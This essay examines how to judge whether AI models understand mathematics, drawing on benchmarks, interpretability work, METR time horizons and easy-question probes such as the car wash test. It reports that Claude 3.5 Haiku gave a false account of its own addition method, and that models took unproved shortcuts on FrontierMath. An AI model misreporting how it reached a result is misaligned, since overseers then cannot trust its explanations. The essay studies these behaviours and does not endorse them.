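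A model can take shortcuts even on very hard tests. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of OpenAI's o3-mini-high working on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the records ended in a correct answer, and in a substantial minority of those the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning. In one case it noticed a pattern, assumed without proof that the pattern always held, and used it to calculate the right answer. A model can't realistically guess a FrontierMath answer directly, but it can sometimes reach one by correctly guessing an intermediate step.

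Asking for a full proof closes this gap. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' complete solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers ran the models within hours of the problems' release, before the solutions could enter any training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% of the marks and every other model earned less than 5%, although models at the time did very well on competitions that check only the final number. Those scores are now far out of date, but they show how much results can differ between the two ways of grading.

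### Methods that people don't use

A model may also reach correct answers by a general method that no person would use. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret and traced how those parts influenced one another. They then checked their account by suppressing parts of the model and observing how its output changed.

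One of their examples was 36 + 59. Two processes inside the model worked on this sum at the same time. One estimated its size at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it.

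When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned this explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add. Beger and colleagues found that a model's grid followed from the rule it stated in over 90% of the ConceptARC cases they examined. That makes the rules useful evidence, but there is reason for some caution, because Haiku's explanation also fitted its answer and was still a false account of how it had reached it.

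Haiku's last-digit process was also active in texts that call for addition without mentioning it, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. Its method is therefore not a shortcut in the sense of working only on the test. This does not settle whether such a method can amount to understanding.

If two methods give the same answers, correct answers can't show which one was used, however hard the questions are, but mistakes may. If Haiku's estimate were off by a little more than five, the last digit would still be right and the answer would be wrong by exactly ten. A pupil who forgets to carry is also wrong by ten, but only in sums that require carrying, and her answer is always too low. Haiku's method should produce answers that are too high as well as too low. To tell the methods apart, a tester would have to find such errors by using numbers large enough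 to make the estimate unreliable, or examine the model's internals, as Anthropic did.

### Many attempts and a checker

A system that is bad at finding an answer may still succeed if it can try often and recognise a success. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, a system that makes 500 attempts will succeed at least once about 99.3% of the time. Someone who sees only the successful attempt cannot distinguish this system from one that solves the problem every time.

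This requires a checker, such as software that verifies proofs. Without one, the right answer is hard to pick out from the wrong ones. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven independent attempts at a problem he had written for FrontierMath's Tier 4. The solution has seven steps, each needing its own insight. Together, the attempts covered most of the solution, but only one reached the correct number, and a user without the answer key would have had little reason to pick it.

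Several attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4 and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. It scored 38%, the same as the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored in a single run.

Developers can try many different problems, as well as try a single problem many times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in early 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that successes on open problems go viral while failures rarely get published. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of such problems to his colleagues. At the time of Tao's warning, a database of attempts to solve them with AI showed a success rate of only one or two percent, with most of the successes on easier problems.

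In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical essay, accepts that the result is important but says that OpenAI had probably tried many open problems before its model solved one. To show that the new model was more capable, OpenAI would have had to give the same problem to older models. The essay reports that a mathematician then got a model already available to the public to reproduce the result. This is limited evidence that the public model could have found the disproof on its own, because a person who already knows that the conjecture is false can steer a model towards a disproof.

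Epoch AI made a better comparison after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time under Epoch's test conditions. This makes a single lucky run an unlikely explanation, but it also means that the solution did not set GPT-5.4 Pro apart from those three models.

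To account for repeated attempts, testers can choose the problems in advance, limit the number of attempts and the money spent on each, and publish the failures. These steps show how much searching a success required, though they don't make searching impossible.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass Turing's test using only memory and search. It would store a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within, say, an hour, and look up each reply. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and he concluded that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent.

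Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A machine could not pass by storing an answer to every possible input, because there are too many. Nearly all strings of 100 words, which is less than a minute of conversation, are nonsense. But even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹⁷⁰ to store, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

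Block's machine shows that a perfect score is logically compatible with no understanding, but not that this is likely in any existing system. A real model stores far less than a lookup would need, so it has to work out most of its replies to new questions in some other way. Blind search is ruled out too, because there are too many possible strings of symbols for a program trying them at random to find a long proof, even with a perfect checker. Something has to direct the search towards promising ideas, though it could still be less than understanding. The machine that judges large numbers by their last digit needs hardly any memory and can still give an answer for new numbers.

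### New and open problems

The best argument for hard tests is that a system that passes one must have some effective way of working with the concepts involved. It can't recall the solution to a new problem, rely on a lucky guess when it has to give a proof, or search blindly through a very large number of possible solutions.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 uses private problems whose answers the writers already know. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31%, up from a previous best of 19% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).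 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on this version (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September.

Part of the rise comes from the corrections, since even a perfect solver would probably have lost marks on the old version. But they can't explain a rise from 6.3% to 97.6% in little more than a year. Memorised answers are also a poor explanation, since most of the problems have never been public.

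Even when a problem is private, part of its solution may already exist somewhere without the writer's knowledge. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI found that it had apparently used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Finding and applying an obscure paper is a useful skill, but the problem was written to test a different one.

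An open problem has no known solution for a model to find. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It works without human help or internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

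Five models took the test. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four settled none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to 5 of 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

One of the additional results concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* whole numbers with this property. With powers of two, it is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that bring it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős believed it could never go below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a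 set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384.

The repeated attempts are some of the best evidence against luck. GPT-6 Astra settled one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts and another in all four. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that each group of solutions contained three distinct arguments. The model could therefore settle both conjectures reliably and in more than one way. It failed on most of the other conjectures, with no successes in 172 completed attempts on 56 of them.

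By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch does not count solutions from outside its official runs towards any model's score, and they can't be used to calculate a success rate under the benchmark's budget. But they do show that AI systems can solve more than 2 of the 68 problems.

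First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published, so each problem has a known solution that is not in the training data. Scientific American reported that no model came close to solving all of the project's first ten problems, published in February 2026. In the third round, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built on top of GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Extra computing therefore helped, but GPT-6 Astra solved most of the problems without it.

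### What a solved problem leaves undecided

Bayes' rule shows why these results matter more than ordinary exam scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of systems that understand a field would solve a given open problem within the budget, and that 0.01% of systems without understanding would do so. A solution then multiplies the odds of understanding by 100. A failure divides them by only about 1.01, because almost every system would fail either way, as would almost every mathematician. The 51 Erdős problems still unsolved in October are therefore hardly evidence that AI systems don't understand mathematics. A model can even fail after finding a correct argument, because Lean may lack standard results that the argument relies on, which the model then has to prove too. In a simple-failure probe, by contrast, a wrong answer counts for much more than a right one.

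The weak point is the 0.01% estimate of the chance that a system would solve an open problem without understanding the field. Nobody knows how to measure that chance. If there is some way to solve such problems without understanding, the true figure could be much higher, and a solution would be weaker evidence of understanding.

A machine might pass a hard test by recombining existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a method that everyone had overlooked. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and yielded to simple variations on familiar arguments. Bloom tried to avoid such problems this time, but he can't be sure he succeeded, and experts may take a long time to decide how much of a new proof is original. This objection has limited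 force, because mathematicians also build proofs mostly out of existing ideas, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand them. Recombination would count against a model only if it were blind, and blind recombination, like blind search, would have to get through an enormous number of possibilities.

It is harder to tell how much of the work came from trial and error. The model can use Lean throughout its attempt, so it can write part of a proof, see it fail and try another until the money runs out. Two systems could submit the same valid proof after very different amounts of trial and error. Epoch publishes records of some attempts, which readers can use to judge whether the model was following an idea or trying one variation after another.

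Understanding a domain takes more than proving one statement, even if the proof came from a clear idea. One of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled involves colouring a graph, a network of points and lines, so that connected points never share a colour. A mathematician who settled it could certainly colour a network of five points, or notice when someone had coloured one wrongly, because people learn the simple uses of a concept long before they reach research questions. A model's training does not have to follow that order, so the proof is not evidence that the model can handle the simple cases.

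## If a system solves the hard problems, will it solve the easy ones?

Every difficulty-based test relies on the assumption that anyone who can solve the hard problems in a subject can also solve the easier ones. In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman made this idea precise. On a perfect *Guttman scale*, everyone who answers a question correctly also answers all the easier ones correctly. Five questions allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only six fit a perfect scale, one for each score from 0 to 5. A person who scores 3 must therefore have solved the three easiest questions.

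The table shows invented results for three people and two machines, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A violation is a pair of questions where the test-taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong.

| | Addition | Fractions | Algebra | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
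| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Ben and Machine B have the same score, but Machine B fails at addition. People don't form a perfect scale either, since someone like Carla may misread the algebra question. Psychologists therefore often use a looser version, in which the chance of success falls as the difficulty rises. It describes averages, so it can hold for a machine that still fails some very easy questions. Language models fit this looser version fairly well, but they violate the strict one.

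The order of the questions by difficulty also depends on who takes the test. If addition and algebra were the two hardest topics for machines, Machine B would fit a perfect scale, and its violations in the table would only show that the order for machines differs from the order for humans. But no single order fits both machines, because Machine A solved algebra and failed single-variable calculus, while Machine B did the reverse.

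### How people generalise from one answer

People seem to assume that a language model that can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change them.

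According to its predictions, people change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change how people expect the model to do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make them doubt it. This reasoning is sound if abilities form a Guttman scale, because a model that fails an easy question will then also fail a harder one, while a model that solves the easy question may or may not solve the harder one.

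The same reasoning can mislead people about machines. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the stronger one can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the weaker model only arithmetic questions, it gets 100% right. If the user gives the stronger model equal numbers of questions on all three topics, it gets 67% right. The stronger model therefore makes more mistakes in use, even though it does at least as well as the weaker one on any given question.

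To measure this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched a model's answers. Each question contributes

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the estimated probability that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and setting it to 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched expectations best at the lower standard, with a rescaled score of 0.569, and worst at the higher one, with 0.379. Its last place is weak evidence, because the scores at the higher standard all lay between 0.379 and 0.392 and the researchers used their trained model's predictions in place of people's actual estimates. It does show that GPT-4's greater ability brought no clear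 benefit to a cautious user.

### Errors on easy questions

The best-known evidence against cumulative ability in machines comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA families and the open BLOOM project, on questions from five domains, each with its own measure of difficulty.

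| Domain | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgements |
| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as a timetable | Length of the text and amount of change |

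The researchers used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. They also asked the models each question in 15 different wordings.

Success fell as difficulty rose in almost every case, as the looser version of the scale requires. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% of them right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The one exception was science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this pattern by aiming for high benchmark totals, since solving one more hard question raises a total as much as solving one more easy one.

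These results are now dated, and the easiest questions were not always trivial. Unscrambling "efe" had a difficulty of about 18, which means that, based on the survey, nearly one person in five would fail. Anagrams may also be unusually hard for language models, which process tokens instead of single letters. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of failures by later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

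*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) tested the assumption more directly, using pairs of an easier and a harder problem. When GPT-4 solved the harder problem, it also solved the easier one 92.2% of the time, the best result of any model in the study. It failed the easier one in the other 7.8% of cases. The paper calls it undisputed that someone proficient in calculus can do simpler arithmetic, but people also make slips, so we would need a human baseline to know how unusual 7.8% is.

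Some apparent failures are mistakes in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) introduces *platinum benchmarks*, which are existing benchmarks cleaned of such mistakes. It proposes using them to find a model's reliability frontier, the hardest benchmark on which the model scores 100%. Its six mathematics benchmarks range from single arithmetic operations to high-school problems. On a perfect Guttman scale, a model would solve some problems at the level just above its frontier and none at higher levels, so the number it solves at those higher levels indicates how far it departs from the scale.

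A small change can make a model unreliable on a problem it usually solves. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models themselves had rated easy. Except on the very hardest problems, those ratings had little to do with which problems the models could solve, so they are a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found no systematic relation between a task's difficulty and how well models handled small disturbances.

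### Does human effort predict machine success?

The strongest evidence for a shared order of difficulty comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It has about 230 tasks, many of them in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the probability that a model succeeds is

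p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's *50% time horizon*.

This formula assumes that success falls as tasks take humans longer, so a good fit could partly reflect the choice of curve. METR therefore also tried curves that were free to rise. One of them predicted success on held-out groups of tasks about as well as the standard curve did, so the assumption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. METR still considers human time a very imperfect proxy for a task's difficulty for a model. The times are also uncertain, and METR estimates that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value.

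Models also tend to work longer on the questions that take people longer. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the number of tokens it uses is a rough measure of effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* found that this number predicts people's response times, both between questions and between kinds of task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of task.

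Such a correlation could arise partly because longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length and still found a clear relation for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The match may be weaker on less familiar material. On ARC puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. The highest accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank. People tended to give up on puzzles they couldn't solve, while the models kept going.

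Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, changed how much effort two models put into their reasoning and found that the match with human times stayed about the same. They conclude that models acquire this match during training. But two systems can find the same questions demanding and still solve them differently, and a model that spends little effort on an easy question can still get it wrong. The studies of effort therefore support the looser version of the scale but not the strict one.

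On some tasks, human difficulty is also a poor guide to what models find difficult. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on language models that grade schoolchildren's short answers. How well human graders agreed with each other on a question did not reliably predict how well the models agreed with the human grades. One likely reason is that models have more difficulty with children's spelling than teachers do.

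### What a smooth curve can hide

METR's curve makes it possible to work out roughly how often a model that succeeds on long tasks should fail on short ones. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. It reached 80% success on tasks of 27 minutes, as METR reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. These two points determine how steep the curve is:

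β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.585

For a task that takes a person one minute, the same formula then gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.585 × ln 289)) ≈ 0.96

The curve implies that Claude Opus 4.5 would fail about 4% of one-minute tasks. This rate is extrapolated from two summary figures, not measured. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later found that its fitting procedure had made the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the predicted success on short tasks. For comparison, METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between 0.5% and 1% of trivial tasks, though not every one-minute task is trivial.

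The model could average 96% on one-minute tasks in two ways. It might have a 4% chance of failing any given task, much as people slip now and then. Or it might always solve 96% of the tasks and never solve the other 4%, perhaps because they all involve something it doesn't understand. A curve fitted to the averages would look the same in both cases. Repeating each task can distinguish them, because a model that failed at random 4% of the time would almost never fail the same task eight times in a row.

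*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that GPT-5 followed instructions about the number of words 96.0% of the time. It succeeded on all ten versions in a set of nearly identical instructions 88.0% of the time. As a rough check, if every version had carried an independent 4% chance of failure, GPT-5 would have passed only about 66% of the sets (0.96¹⁰). Its failures were therefore probably concentrated in certain sets.

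Clusters can also occur among longer tasks. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts about 57% success on three-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. A commenter on the forum where METR's results appeared read them as showing that the model actually succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour tasks. If that is right, the model did better on the longer tasks. Most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, so the subject may have mattered more than the length, but there were too few to be sure.

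METR's 2026 results show that recent models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. These failures can even raise a model's 50% time horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve stayed high up to longer tasks and then dropped more steeply. Judged by the 50% horizon alone, the model would seem to have become worse, although its results had improved.

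### Predicting success question by question

Researchers often call a model's ability *jagged* when it is strong in some areas and weak in others that people would expect to be easier. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this unevenness by rating difficulty on 18 scales instead of one. Its method, ADeLe, rates how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and of different fields of knowledge. Most of the ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

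The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and trained a program to predict from the ratings whether each model would answer a question correctly. They scored the program by the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on questions like those it had trained on, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Another program, which learned directly from the text of the questions, did as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new kinds of task.

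Rating each kind of demand on its own scale can explain some cases where a model seems to do worse on easier problems. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easier half of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Based on reasoning alone, the model should have done better on GPQA, which requires less of it, but GPQA also requires far more scientific knowledge, which ADeLe rates separately. On each of the 18 scales, the models' success tended to fall as the demand rose, so their abilities look more cumulative within a scale than across all of them.

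However, separating the scales also narrows what a hard test can show. One question is now clearly easier than another only if it demands no more on any scale. A research problem in algebra may require exceptional reasoning but no sense of where things are in a room. The question about Jack and Jill sitting side by side requires a little of that sense, so a model that solves the algebra problem may still get this question wrong.

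ADeLe doesn't predict every failure either. On a new benchmark, the program would put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is well behind the models of 2026. A model's ability is rated 4 if it should solve half the questions at level 4, so we should also expect some failures at lower levels. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is, which may help predict failures on simple but unfamiliar questions. But a question that people or GPT-4o rate as ordinary may still be unfamiliar to the model, because their ratings can't reflect exactly what was in its training data.

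## How are simple failures found, and what have they shown?

Models get most easy questions right, so anyone looking for simple failures has to choose questions carefully. In *On Artifice and Intelligence* (2023), Sher looked for questions where understanding the concept leads to one answer and familiar word associations lead to another.

### Sher's four rules

Sher's first rule is to keep the problem easy but make it look unusual. In December 2022 he asked ChatGPT, in a roundabout way, whether a human or a dog would be better at mathematics, and he used the word "dog" in his description of the human. ChatGPT got the question wrong, and its explanation mentioned only dogs. When he asked the same thing directly, it gave the obvious answer.

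He also advises reducing a problem to its bare structure, so that familiar words give no help. The question about Jack and Jill does this, because the two names don't suggest who is happy. After its first wrong answer, GPT-4 tried four more times. It answered correctly once, answered incorrectly once, and claimed twice that the situation was impossible. Microsoft's Bing chatbot got the question right in one of its three modes, but failed in that mode too when Sher put Jack and Jill in a laundromat.

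The third rule is to combine two facts that the system already gets right. GPT-4 correctly answered that a student can be older than a professor and that a man cannot be older than his mother. It then failed a question about a mother and son that also mentioned their occupations. If a system gets each of two facts right 99% of the time, it gets both right at least 98% of the time, so a system that can combine them should rarely fail the combined question.

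Finally, Sher recommends rewording a question in a way that shouldn't change the answer. GPT-4 answered that you need one hand to use "a pair of chopsticks" but two to use "chopsticks".

Sher's most striking example concerns prime numbers. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list is complete. GPT-4 could explain the proof, and even rewrite it as a poem or a Platonic dialogue. Some AI researchers concluded that it had a "flexible and general understanding" of the concepts. But when Sher asked whether there are more prime numbers or more fish in the sea, GPT-4 usually got it wrong, although it could also tell him that the number of fish is finite.

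GPT-4 had trouble with the concept of a prime, too. It agreed that multiplying a prime by some other number can give a whole number. But when Sher asked whether N could be prime if N times some other number was a whole number, it generally answered no. The correct answer is yes, since 5 is prime and 5 × 2 = 10.

These answers were all given between December 2022 and April 2023, and GPT-4 already got the question about the dog right. Current models may have learned the published questions, as Sher feared, so newer questions are a better guide to what these models can do. Sher says that the failures were not rare and that he could always find one within a few minutes, but he doesn't report how many questions he tried.

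### Earlier versions of the method

Researchers were writing such questions long before ChatGPT. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge as an alternative to Turing's test. In one well-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. If you change "big" to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that always picks the first object gets only one of the two right.

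Davis later wrote about science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. In one, someone has spilled a little bleach into his milk and wonders if he can drink it as long as he is careful not to swallow the bleach. Facts this obvious rarely appear in writing, so they may be missing from the text a program learns from. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes.

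### Walk or drive to the car wash?

The best-known recent probe began as a social media post in February 2026. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

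Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, then put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. In a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". He then ran every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
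| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Over the 530 repeated runs, the models were right 20% of the time, almost the same as in the single run. But the single run did not reliably predict how an individual model would do. Only five of the 11 models that had passed it were right in every repeated run. Another of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong in all ten. It had first recommended driving for a bad reason, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking.

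Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive", the correct answer. He writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but in his table seven models scored higher than 71.5%, which leaves 46.

The human result makes a single wrong answer much weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand the situation. Presumably nearly everyone in the survey knew that a car has to be at the car wash, and many of those who chose "walk" were answering in a hurry. If a system that understands the situation also failed 28.5% of the time, one failure would divide the odds that a model understands it by at most 3.5 (1/0.285). Ten failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since a system that failed at random 28.5% of the time would do that only about once in 280,000 tries. But if the wording misleads a model in the same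 way each time, ten failures are little more informative than one.

A model's answer can also depend on its settings. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that most of the failing models were small or had "thinking" (written-out reasoning) switched off. Christopher Horrocks found much the same for OpenAI's models in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. By May 2026 he had collected 89 runs on consumer chat products, of which 34 were outright failures. Every GPT model he tested failed with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. With thinking off, four of them gave the same wrong answer word for word, so these are not four independent failures. He tried each setting only once, which isn't enough to show how often a model fails.

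The surrounding text can matter even more. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With nothing added, the model was never right. When told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. When told about the car and where it was parked, it was right only 30% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same instructions, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When those instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, it scored 0 out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

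Publishing the question seems to have changed the answers too. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose to take the car. One of them, Sonar Pro, referred to the published car wash test and repeated its explanation of why models fail. The new question also gave the option as "take my car" instead of "drive", which may have made it easier to notice that the car was needed.

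### Larger sets of easy questions

A single question can't show how common such mistakes are. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, five of each of 20 types. In one type, which resembles the car wash question, someone whose boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore must choose between walking and sailing there. In another, someone whose internet is down must choose between searching online for a solution and calling the provider.

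Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking switched on did best, at 80.3%. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%. The two hardest types were the car wash type, on which the models averaged 40%, and one about what someone could see from a particular position.

Tang also measured consistency, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run. Consistency was 6 to 16 percentage points lower than accuracy, and 10.3 points lower on average. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 74.3% accurate but answered 58% of the questions correctly in every run.

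It is unclear how many times each model answered each question. Tang reports ten runs, but the results list 300 responses per model, which is three per question. The results for individual question types also suggest three runs. Switching thinking on changed some of them by 26.7 percentage points, which matches 4 out of 15 responses (five questions, three runs each) but is impossible with 50 responses (ten runs each).

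Using only three runs per question probably made the models look more consistent than ten runs would have. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right three times in a row about half the time, but ten times in a row only about 11% of the time. With so few runs, an apparent effect of thinking on one type of question may also come from just three or four answers.

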